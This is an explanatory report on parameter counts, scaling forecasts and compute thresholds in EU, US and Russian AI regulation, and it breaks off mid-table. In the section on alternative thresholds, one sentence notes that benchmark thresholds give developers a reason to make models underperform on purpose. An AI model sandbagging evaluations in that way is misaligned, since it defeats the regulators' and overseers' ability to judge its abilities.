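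*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates how high a score a given amount of compute can reach. For closed models with known training compute, it fits an upper boundary to scores on GPQA Diamond. A simple S-shaped curve gave nearly the same boundary as a much more flexible one. Such a boundary suits a forecaster who wants to know what the best developers could achieve, because an average includes many poorly trained models.

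Parameter count predicts capability least well when the models compared come from different companies and years. At the rate of improvement Li found on GPQA Diamond, a forecast based on size but not release date would be about 24 points too low after a year.

### Measuring progress directly

Some forecasters leave out the inputs and extrapolate a measure of capability instead. The best-known example is the time horizon used by METR, an organization that tests AI models, mostly on software tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to finish it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate.

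In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave longer doubling times for earlier periods, at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt also observed that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not produced any very large jump.

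The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which come from few attempts and sometimes from guesses. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is only about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in about September 2027, and an error of that size would move the date to May 2027 or January 2028. ErnestScribbler also notes that the doubling time could be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which nobody outside METR can test.

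Epoch AI found that several other measures have also clearly risen faster since developers introduced reasoning models in 2024, but warns that the acceleration may not extend beyond work such as programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. METR's tasks lean towards the same kind of work, so a forecast for law or management would need its own data. Forecasters also cannot use a trend in horizons to anticipate a shortage of chips or money that might end it, and trends in compute are better for that purpose.

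None of these measures requires a parameter count. Time horizons kept growing while frontier models shrank, and the growth of time horizons has since sped up by much more than one would expect from any change in model size.

### When size is a reasonable basis for a forecast

Model size is most useful for forecasting when a developer is planning the next model in a family. Suppose a developer has trained several models with up to 8 billion parameters, always on 20 tokens per parameter, and wants to predict the loss of a 30-billion-parameter model. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the loss would fall from 2.16 at 8 billion parameters to 2.03 at 30 billion. If the developer ran out of text and trained the larger model on the same 160 billion tokens as the 8-billion one, the loss would fall only to 2.09, half the improvement. The forecast is therefore justified only if the developer keeps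 training on 20 tokens per parameter.

The architecture, text quality, numerical precision and share of active parameters must also stay the same, or the developer must correct for each change. Predicting a benchmark score requires the models to use the same amount of computation to answer. The target should be either loss, an average over many tasks, or factual recall, because individual skills are much harder to predict. The developer can check most of these conditions before training starts, but an outsider who has only a parameter count, official or rumoured, can check hardly any.

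## Parameter counts in legislation

Legislators need a threshold that developers can apply before they build a model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the EU, the United States and Russia have used parameter counts to help set such thresholds, most often at one billion parameters. Their legal force varies widely. Russia uses a parameter count in a binding definition, the EU mentions one in an explanatory passage, and the only current US example is in a bill that has not left committee.

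### The EU's billion-parameter recital

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act's binding definition of these models includes no parameter count, but under its *Recital 98*, "models with at least a billion of parameters" should count as general if their developers trained them on a large amount of data using self-supervision. In self-supervision, a model learns from data without labels written by people, for example by predicting the next token. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and guide its interpretation, but they create no duties by themselves.

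The recital gives a reason to treat a model with a billion parameters as general. It does not exempt smaller models, and it presents parameter count as only one possible sign of generality. It also leaves "a large amount of data" undefined.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Heavier duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can designate others.

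The EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* lists seven criteria for those designations, starting with the number of parameters. The others are the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, reach in the EU market and the number of registered users. The Commission must take parameter count into account, but the annex sets no threshold for it and gives it no special weight. In principle, the Commission could cite a very large total parameter count when designating a mixture-of-experts model whose training compute was below the 10²⁵ threshold.

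### From a billion parameters to 10²³ operations

In July 2025, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* replaced the recital's number with a test that providers can apply. A model should normally count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

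The Commission chose compute because it combines model size and the number of training examples in a single figure that providers can estimate fairly easily, so one threshold can cover both. The requirement about outputs reflects the Commission's view that a model which generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

According to the Commission, 10²³ operations is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, such a model reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Larger models reach it with much less text:

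| Parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10²³ operations | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 28 trillion | 46,000 |
| 1 billion | 17 trillion | 17,000 |
| 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 340 |
| 29 billion | 575 billion | 20 |

A developer who followed Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would therefore meet the compute criterion only at about 29 billion parameters. A model with a billion parameters, the figure in the recital, would reach 10²³ operations only if its developer overtrained it heavily, as developers now usually do with small models.

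The Commission had first proposed a threshold of 10²² operations. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison, shows that the working paper also treated the criterion as a rebuttable presumption, whereas the final guidelines call it indicative. The Commission explains in a footnote that it raised the threshold tenfold because it had removed several models below 10²³ operations from its original examples. It judged these models unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

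Eight examples remain, all unnamed. The table recalculates compute from parameters and tokens where the guidelines give both.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Compute (10²³ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.75 |
| B (images) | 1 | – | about 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 36 | 1.3 |
| D | 1.5 | 18 | 1.7 |
| E | 1.7 | 36 | 3.7 |
| F | 2.5 | 12 | 1.8 |
| G | 2.6 | 10 | 1.6 |
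| H | 1 | – | 6.5 |

A test based on parameter count alone would classify Models A and C the opposite way from the compute threshold. Model A has nearly four times as many parameters as the recital requires but falls below the compute threshold, while Model C exceeds the threshold with only 60% of the required parameters.

A parameter threshold might also sort the models more accurately by ability. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.10 for Model A and 2.27 for Model C. Even with unlimited text, Model C would only reach 2.24. If the formula is right, the compute threshold covers the weaker model, C, but not the stronger one, A. This is very uncertain, because Model C trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter, far outside the range of the original experiments, and better text could have narrowed the gap. Either way, compute keeps rising in proportion to the number of training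 tokens, even when more text hardly improves the model.

Two other examples show what a single number can leave out. Model G's developer had only 61 billion tokens of data, though the recital refers to a large amount of data. Going through them 164 times took as much compute as training on 10 trillion tokens of fresh text. The Commission estimated Model H's compute from the number of hours the chips ran, assuming that they worked at half their peak speed. By the 6ND rule, this estimate would imply about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the table. The chips may have been much less efficient than the Commission assumed, or they may have spent part of the time on other work, such as running a teacher model for distillation.

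A model's actual generality can override the criterion in either direction. A speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations meets the criterion because it generates text and exceeds the threshold, but it is not general-purpose if it can do nothing else. Conversely, a model trained with fewer than 10²³ operations is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission expects both cases to be exceptional, but Model A could be one of them, so its provider can't safely rely on the compute figure alone.

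### Orders and bills in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), used a higher number. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that "contains at least tens of billions of parameters" and meets several other conditions. The most important was that the model performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

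The phrase "tens of billions" has no exact lower limit. It might mean at least ten billion or at least twenty billion. Either way, a model with 5 billion parameters would have fallen outside the definition, however dangerous it was. Such a threshold becomes outdated as smaller models improve. Google's Gemma 3 27B would probably have met the size condition, while the newer Gemma 4 E2B, with 5.1 billion parameters in total, would not, even though it does better in mathematics and programming with its reasoning mode on.

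President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. In June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he ordered agencies to identify "covered frontier models" with a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and asked companies to submit new models for voluntary review. The benchmark measures something much closer to the risk itself, but nobody can use it until a model exists.

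In Congress, Representative Don Beyer's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* used much of the executive order's definition but lowered the parameter threshold. It defined a foundation model as one that, among other conditions, "generally contains at least 1,000,000,000 parameters". The word "generally" leaves room for smaller models. The bill would have required companies to publish information about their models' training data and performance, but only if a model had over 30,000 monthly users or produced over 100,000 outputs a month.

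Beyer and two colleagues introduced a new version, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, in March 2026. It keeps the billion-parameter wording but applies to a company only if its model meets at least one of four further conditions:

- it performs well, or easily could, at tasks that pose a significant risk
- it has more than 10 million monthly users
- people download it more than 10 million times a month
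- its training took more than 10²⁶ operations

The parameter threshold is almost certainly redundant for the last condition, because a model with exactly a billion parameters would have to train on about 17 quadrillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. It matters more for small models with many users, since one with 300 million parameters might escape the duties.

The bill would let the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency that would enforce it, update the thresholds for users, downloads and compute, but changing the parameter figure would take a new act of Congress. Companies would have to give information about the computing power used for training, but the bill does not require them to disclose parameter counts. By late August, the bill tracker LegiScan's page on the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action beyond referral to a House committee.

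The 2023 Massachusetts *Bill S.31* relied much more heavily on size. It covered any company operating a generative model "with a capacity of at least one billion parameters", regardless of risk or number of users. These companies would have had to register with the state's attorney general, watermark generated text or make it identifiable in another way, and carry out regular risk assessments. Even a company running OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, would have had to comply.

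Senator Barry Finegold's office drafted the bill with help from ChatGPT and disclosed this in the final section. The bill failed in December 2023, when legislators replaced it with a new draft, according to LegiScan's *Drafted with the help of ChatGPT to regulate generative artificial intelligence models* (2023). Finegold's bill for the 2025–26 session, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (Massachusetts Legislature), is about frontier models instead.

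### Russia's binding threshold

Russia passed a law in July 2026 that regulates "large foundation models" and defines them partly by a count of a billion parameters. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a model must also serve as a basis for other software, apply to many different tasks and perform intellectual tasks at a level comparable to people's. The law took effect on 1 September 2026, but many of its main provisions start only in March 2027.

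Most of the safety duties apply only to developers who seek one of two statuses, "sovereign" or "national". These developers must be under Russian control, process users' requests in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and have their models checked against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". They must also take security measures, set operating rules and keep technical documentation. In return, they become eligible for state support and may train on lawfully obtained copyrighted works without infringing copyright. The government may reserve some uses for models with these statuses.

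The Russian threshold therefore gives access to benefits as well as imposing duties. A developer whose model has 900 million parameters cannot apply for either status, so it has a reason to enlarge the model or use a counting method that gives a higher total. Thresholds that only impose duties give developers a reason to keep models smaller or report lower counts.

Some lighter duties apply more widely. Anyone who provides a large foundation model must tell users who owns the rights to what they create with it. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, note that the law may also cover foreign developers who serve users in Russia. They call the parameter count "a relatively crude threshold" because it covers both small open models that run on local hardware and far larger models.

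The threshold does little to narrow the law's scope. *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by another law firm, Denuo, notes that businesses use foundation models with 3 billion parameters or more, and that specialized software, such as a website's recommendation system, falls outside the law. But the requirement that a model suit many different tasks would exclude most such software even without the threshold.

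A low threshold at least avoids disputes about undisclosed sizes. In *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), the law firm Firm.One lists ChatGPT alongside Russian and Chinese models as examples. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many parameters ChatGPT's models have, but there is little doubt that the leading ones have more than a billion.

### What a parameter criterion offers a legislator

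Developers choose a model's size before training starts, so they can know by then whether a size threshold applies. They also plan training compute in advance, but it rises if they extend the run or train the finished model further. They can predict capability only roughly until they test the model.

Ordinary fine-tuning also leaves a model's parameter count unchanged, so a small company that adapts an open-weight model can check it against a size threshold without knowing anything about the original training. To check it against a compute threshold, the company would need the original developer's records or a reliable estimate of the compute used.

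A regulator can verify the parameter count of any open-weight model, but cannot tell from the finished weights how many tokens the developer trained it on. For closed models, the regulator has to trust the developer or get access to the model. Outside estimates based on factual recall are accurate enough to show that a leading closed model has more than a billion parameters, but often too imprecise to show whether it exceeds a threshold of tens of billions.

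These advantages make a parameter count useful as a low threshold, so that developers of tiny models don't need a legal assessment. It is much less suitable for identifying dangerous models, because models of a given size keep getting more capable. The executive order partly avoided this problem by adding a condition about dangerous capabilities, but its size condition could still exclude a model that met all the others.

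A high threshold also gives developers a reason to design around it. They could distil a large model into one just below the threshold, or reuse layers to get more computation from fewer stored parameters. Avoidance matters less with a threshold of a billion, since developers of leading models would have to give up almost all of the models' capacity for factual knowledge to stay below it. But a developer of a small model could easily choose 990 million parameters instead of a billion, with almost no effect on performance.

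### What the laws leave undefined

None of these laws, orders and bills specifies whether to count total or active parameters, though the Russian and federal American texts refer to what a model "contains", which suggests the total. Ling-mini-beta, the mixture-of-experts model from Ant Group's experiments, has 17.5 billion parameters in total but only 0.85 billion active ones, so it would exceed a one-billion-parameter threshold only if the total were counted. Regulators would still need to distinguish the two counts if they used compute instead, because the 6ND rule requires the active count for mixture-of-experts models. The European Commission uses the total in its version of the formula, but offers that version only for some dense models.

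When a threshold is low, counting embeddings can also determine whether a model exceeds it. By the 12 × layers × width² rule, a model with 40 layers and a width of 1,280 has about 786 million parameters in its layers. With a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, as in Gemma 4, its embedding table adds another 335 million, for a total of 1.12 billion. The model would fall below the threshold if its developer followed Kaplan's practice of leaving embeddings out.

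Ignoring numerical precision is reasonable if the law is meant to count parameters. But a regulator who relies on published figures could still undercount them, because Hugging Face's counter might list a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion parameters at well under a billion. It is also unclear whether weights that pruning has set to zero should count.

The Massachusetts bill defined "parameter" as "any variable or value used to control the operation or output" of a model. Read literally, this includes settings that users can change, such as the maximum length of an answer. Those settings are too few to affect a count of a billion, but the definition doesn't help with harder cases. A better definition would cover every distinct value that training adjusts, including embeddings and inactive experts, count each value once however often the model uses it, and specify whether values of zero count.

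Parameter thresholds are also hard to apply to products that combine several models. A chatbot might send each question to one of ten models with 900 million parameters apiece. The EU's recital refers to individual models, so each would probably count separately and fall below a billion. Russia defines a large foundation model as a computer program, and a program could contain all ten, for a total of 9 billion. The chatbot would work much like a mixture-of-experts model, except that it would pick a network for each question instead of each token. To treat the two alike, a legislator would need a rule for when separate networks form one model. The rule could depend on whether the developer trained them together or sells them only as a single product.

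## Compute thresholds and what they inherit from model size

For the most advanced models, the main thresholds now in force use training compute instead of parameter count. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. But training compute is roughly six times the parameter count times the number of training tokens, so it still depends on parameter count. Regulators still have to decide which parameters to count and how to treat models built from other models, and those decisions can determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

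### The EU threshold and its review

A model that exceeds 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider can argue that it does not. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Since then the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

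A large cluster can now perform 10²⁵ operations in a few days. The European Commission's guidelines assume that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that in practice. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, mention a cluster of 100,000 H100s that xAI switched on in July 2024. That cluster could perform 10²⁵ operations in a little over two days.

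Estimates of how many models exceed the threshold vary widely. Erben and colleagues projected the cumulative number for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models across those dates. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold in the coming months. Even tens would be a lot of work for the Commission's evaluation unit, which had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

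The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without a new law. It has been considering a change since DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, according to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. That July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but by April the Commission still had not committed to an update.

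The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, shown in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, still set the figure at 10²⁵. The Act's scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to risky models, met on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes discussions of topics including evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control, but does not mention the threshold.

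If the compute used for frontier models keeps growing fivefold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, raising the threshold tenfold to 10²⁶ FLOP would offset only about 17 months of growth.

### Which parameters enter the calculation

Consider a mixture-of-experts model with the proportions of Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active ones. Suppose that its developer trains it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

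| Parameters counted | Calculation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 6 × 1 trillion × 15.5 trillion | 9.3 × 10²⁵ |

Counting only active parameters puts this model's training compute at less than a third of the EU threshold, while counting all parameters puts it at more than nine times the threshold. Erben and colleagues say to count only active parameters, as the 6ND rule requires. The Commission's general method gives the same answer because it multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each. By the active count, this model could train on about 52 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold.

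The active count is less clearly the better guide to capability. Meta's dense Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which puts it over the threshold. At 10²² operations, by Tian and colleagues' formula, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3% of its parameters active needs only a seventh of the compute of an equally good dense model. Nobody has tested whether that ratio holds at the much larger scale considered here. If it does, the model in the table, which is under the threshold, would match a dense model trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would be over it. A threshold in raw operations therefore favours efficient designs, which developers already have other good reasons to use.

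Models that reuse their weights create the opposite problem. Geiping and colleagues' looped model stores 3.5 billion parameters and trained on about 800 billion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 1.7 × 10²² operations. But with 32 passes through the loop, each token takes as much arithmetic as it would in a dense model with 50 billion parameters. The forward passes alone took about 8 × 10²² operations, and with a full backward pass through every loop the total would have been 2.4 × 10²³. The team shortened the backward pass, so the true total lies between those two figures, close to the 10²³ operations that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

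Other designs need smaller corrections. Erben and colleagues count only the nonzero weights in networks with Nvidia's 2:4 pattern of zeros. They also count four operations per token instead of six for each parameter that a developer freezes, for example when adding image processing to a finished language model, because training does not calculate updates for frozen parameters.

### Compute from other models

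The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For the general-purpose criterion, providers count only the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the systemic-risk threshold, they count everything that contributes to its capabilities, with some exceptions. The second total can be much larger if the developer used other models to prepare the training data. The Commission published its rules in July 2025, and they differ in places from what Erben and colleagues recommended:

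| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training a teacher for distillation | Exclude | Exclude |
| Generating private synthetic data | Include | Exclude if other models could use the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Exclude | Exclude if other models could use the data |
| Failed experiments | Exclude | Exclude |
| Training models whose weights the developer averages | Include | Include, but count a shared base model once |
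| Training models that become parts of a mixture-of-experts model | Include | Count only the largest |

The distillation rule leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which may be the largest share of the total. In the earlier example of a teacher with 10 billion parameters and a student with 1 billion, training the teacher took 12 × 10²¹ of the 38 × 10²¹ operations. If the developer counts the compute used to run the teacher, as the general rule suggests, the official total is 68% of the actual total. When one teacher is used for many students, its training makes up a smaller share of each student's compute, which is a reasonable argument for leaving it out. But the exclusion also lets a developer train a very large model, keep it in-house and release a strong student that stays below the threshold.

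Synthetic data, or training material written by a model, can matter even more. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters writes 20 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best tenth. The Commission also counts the discarded text, so generating the data takes 2 × 400 billion × 20 trillion, or 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Training a new model with 50 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including those the developer kept, adds 4.5 × 10²⁴. The total is about twice the EU threshold. If the developer published the synthetic data, however, only the 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations would count, less than half the threshold, although the new model's weights would be identical.

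The Commission excludes public synthetic data from the compute count because developers may not be able to tell it apart from other public text. Erben and colleagues would exclude all reusable synthetic data, public or not. They argue that auditors can't easily tell which model wrote a dataset, and that a company that makes its own data should not face a higher count than one that buys the same data. The point about consistency is fair, but the Act's own explanation of cumulative compute explicitly includes synthetic data generation.

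The recommendations for combined models differ most when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from several finished models. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest, because combining models may not create abilities that none of them had. Before any further training, a model built from ten that each took 9 × 10²⁴ operations would count as 9 × 10²⁴ under their rule, which is below the threshold, and as 9 × 10²⁵ under the Commission's. Erben and colleagues admit that developers could use their rule to hide compute, but saw no evidence that anyone was doing so. The Commission's rule is harder to exploit, though it may overstate what the combined model can do.

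When a developer averages the weights of several models, both approaches add up the compute from the separate training runs. Erben and colleagues count a base model common to all of them only once. They also treat averaging successive versions from a single run as ordinary training, so the developer doesn't count the early part of the run again for each version.

### Precision and measurement error

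The Commission counts operations equally at any precision, so a 4-bit training run on Nvidia's Blackwell chips could reach the threshold in as little as a sixth of the time a 16-bit run would take. Equal counting seems fair to developers who use lower precision, because recent 4-bit runs ended with losses only about 1% higher than 16-bit runs on the same number of tokens. If regulators counted a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, a developer could do almost four times as much useful training below the same threshold.

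Erben and colleagues endorse equal counting in the annex to their study, but their main text suggests that the usual 6ND might fall to 0.16ND for networks with 1-bit weights. They get this figure by dividing 6 by 38, the factor by which one such design reduces the energy needed for each operation. This discount reflects a saving in energy, not in the number of operations, and it would be far too generous. In Frantar and colleagues' experiments, a parameter trained at 1 bit was still worth 0.466 of a 16-bit one. With a 38-fold discount, a 1-bit model the size of Llama 3.1 405B trained on the same text would count as about 10²⁴ operations, well under the EU threshold.

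A provider may calculate compute from the model's design, as above, or from the chips it used:

compute = number of chips × hours × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

with the hours converted to seconds. The peak speed has to match the precision, or the estimate will be wrong by a factor of several. The hardware method has the advantage of capturing unusual training techniques automatically. It cannot separate two programs that share a chip, though, and the rules above require a provider to separate the computation it must count from the computation it may ignore. It also fails for synthetic data bought from another company, whose chips the provider can't monitor.

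Across 23 models where both methods were possible, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A model could therefore be estimated at 8 × 10²⁴ operations by one method and 1.1 × 10²⁵ by the other. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both figures and use their geometric mean (the square root of their product). The Commission lets providers choose a method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. If a provider reports 8 × 10²⁴, the true figure may be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵.

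That margin can decide whether the heavier duties apply to a model near the threshold. It matters little to the threshold's general purpose, because frontier training compute grows by 30% in about two months. Disputed choices about how to count active parameters or synthetic data can change the total by far more.

### Computation after release

Cumulative compute covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment. It excludes the computation users later use for longer reasoning or repeated answers, even though these can improve results. Erben and colleagues say this is because such techniques are used downstream, while the threshold is aimed at developers. The amount of computation per answer is also unknown when training begins.

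This reason is weaker for a company that runs its own model, since the company limits how long the model can reason and could tell a regulator those limits. But adding up the operations across all of a model's answers would measure its popularity, because a weak chatbot with a billion users performs more operations than a strong one with a thousand. A regulator would do better to test the model with the most reasoning that the company allows or, if the model is open-weight, the most that a well-funded user could afford.

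Computation of this kind does count when it is part of training. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to search for each move, then about 10¹¹ to learn from the result. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would include the search, because it depended on the current state of the network and would have been much less useful for training a different one.

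The same reasoning applies to language models that learn from their own attempts at problems. For a model with N active parameters, writing a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, so the 6ND rule leaves out a quarter of the total. If the model writes ten answers for each one it learns from, the total per training token rises to 26N. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's training compute after pretraining, much more than had been usual. As that share grows, the 6ND rule becomes less reliable even for dense models.

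### The dispute over compute and risk

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these thresholds in a 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is weak and changing, partly because small models often outperform larger ones. In the same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a first filter. They argue that crossing the threshold should trigger closer scrutiny, and that regulators should use other evidence to judge the model's risk. Heim also co-wrote the EU study, which answers Hooker's objections one by one, so it is better read as one side's reply than as a neutral verdict.

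Some of the evidence in the study supports Hooker. Allen AI's Tülu 405B, a version of Llama 3.1, was trained in one stage on pairs of better and worse answers. This stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, and raised the average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. In another experiment, a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. Training on good synthetic examples can therefore greatly improve a particular skill while barely changing total training compute.

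Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which those with more training compute generally had lower loss. They also point out that final training that uses little compute works best on a model that has already had extensive pretraining. Both observations fit Owen's finding that compute predicts general ability better than individual skills. This makes compute good enough as a first filter if the main danger comes from generally capable models, but not if a small model with one dangerous skill can do comparable harm.

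For such small models, Erben and colleagues rely on the Commission's power to designate models that fall below the threshold. This is a sensible backup, but someone has to notice the model and gather evidence, and the Commission's evaluation unit is small. In early 2026, the Commission also listed further work on the criteria for systemic risk among its lower priorities, according to LexisNexis. Hooker's objection is therefore stronger in practice than the text of the Act suggests.

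Hooker also objects that nobody has justified the numbers 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ scientifically, and that a fixed number goes out of date. Erben and colleagues largely agree. They propose choosing a threshold that covers about 10 to 20 of the most advanced models and revising it regularly. They recommended 10²⁶ because 10²⁵ would cover many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. By that logic, the threshold should have risen again by now, since with fivefold annual growth the equivalent figure would be 5 × 10²⁶ after a year.

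The main crux is whether the line should follow the frontier or a fixed level of ability. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Frontier training runs keep growing, which is a reason to raise it. Suppose that methods improve threefold each year and frontier compute grows fivefold. A threshold of 10²⁵ would then have to change as follows after three years:

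| Aim | New threshold |
|---|---|
| Cover models with the same ability as before | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Cover models equally close to the frontier | 1.25 × 10²⁷ |

The two answers differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so no single number can serve both aims. Following the frontier keeps the regulator's workload manageable and directs attention to abilities that nobody has studied yet. But models with a given ability escape the presumption once larger ones overtake them. Erben and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that society adapts, for example by using other AI systems for defence. That may be true of many cyberattacks, because software companies can fix the flaws. The argument is much less obvious for biological weapons, since a model that can help someone make one does not become less dangerous when a better model appears.

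### Other possible thresholds

A good threshold would be known before training, easy to verify, hard to game and closely tied to risk. None of the obvious candidates passes all four tests:

| Measure | Known before training? | Verifiable? | Hard to game? | Tied to risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Yes | Easily for open-weight models | No | Weakly |
| Training compute | Approximately | Partly | Partly | Moderately |
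| Training cost | Approximately | Partly | Partly | About as well as compute |
| Benchmark scores | No | Yes, with access to the model | No | Most directly |
| Number of users | No | Mostly, for hosted models | Mostly | Only to how widely harm could spread |
| A company's total AI spending | Yes | Through its accounts | Mostly | Indirectly |

Compute does best on the first test. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers usually know whether a run will exceed the threshold by the last weeks before it starts, when they commit the chips. Notifying the regulator then gives it time to prepare, though there is no model to test yet.

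Verifying compute is harder. A regulator could compare the two estimation methods, or ask cloud companies which customers used tens of thousands of connected chips. But about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and a developer could split its training between several providers. A regulator could also look for models that perform too well for their reported compute. This might catch a false report, but it would also flag an honest developer who used distillation, because the official count omits the compute used to train the teacher model.

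Training cost is easier for the public to understand than compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million. But cost has most of the weaknesses of compute and some others. Lawmakers would have to specify whether salaries and failed experiments count, and the price of computation falls by about a quarter each year, so a fixed sum buys an increasingly large training run.

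Benchmarks are the best option for judging a finished model because they measure ability directly. Using them as a threshold, however, gives developers a reason to make a model underperform. Scores also depend on the wording of questions and the time allowed for reasoning, and a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Erben and colleagues suggest combining many benchmarks into one score to make the result less sensitive to any one test. But an average can be a misleading measure of risk, because a model with mediocre scores overall might be excellent at finding software flaws.

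The number of users is a poor guide to how severe a harm could be. A model with fifty users might help one of them carry out a serious attack. But a faulty model with a hundred million users can cause a lot of harm without any exceptional abilities, so user counts are useful alongside a measure of capability. They work badly for open-weight models, because one download can serve any number of people.

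Regulators could impose duties on any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI computation each year, instead of setting a threshold for each model. This would avoid most of the problems of counting parameters and compute, because it would not matter which parameters were active, whether a distilled model's total included its teacher, or how many models the developer had merged. The regulator could also examine powerful models that the company never released. But a company's spending does not show which of its models are risky. A large company might spend the money on harmless products, while a small one could add a dangerous skill to an open-weight model for very little. The rule would therefore still need a test of the models themselves.

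### Where size in bytes helps

A regulator sometimes needs to know who could run a copy of a model, or how quickly someone could steal it. The right measure for these questions is the size of the weights in bytes, which depends on their precision and on the total rather than active parameter count.

The table shows how many H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, are needed to hold the weights alone, and how long it takes to copy the weights over a gigabit-per-second connection.

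| Model | Size | Chips | Copying time |
|---|---|---|---|
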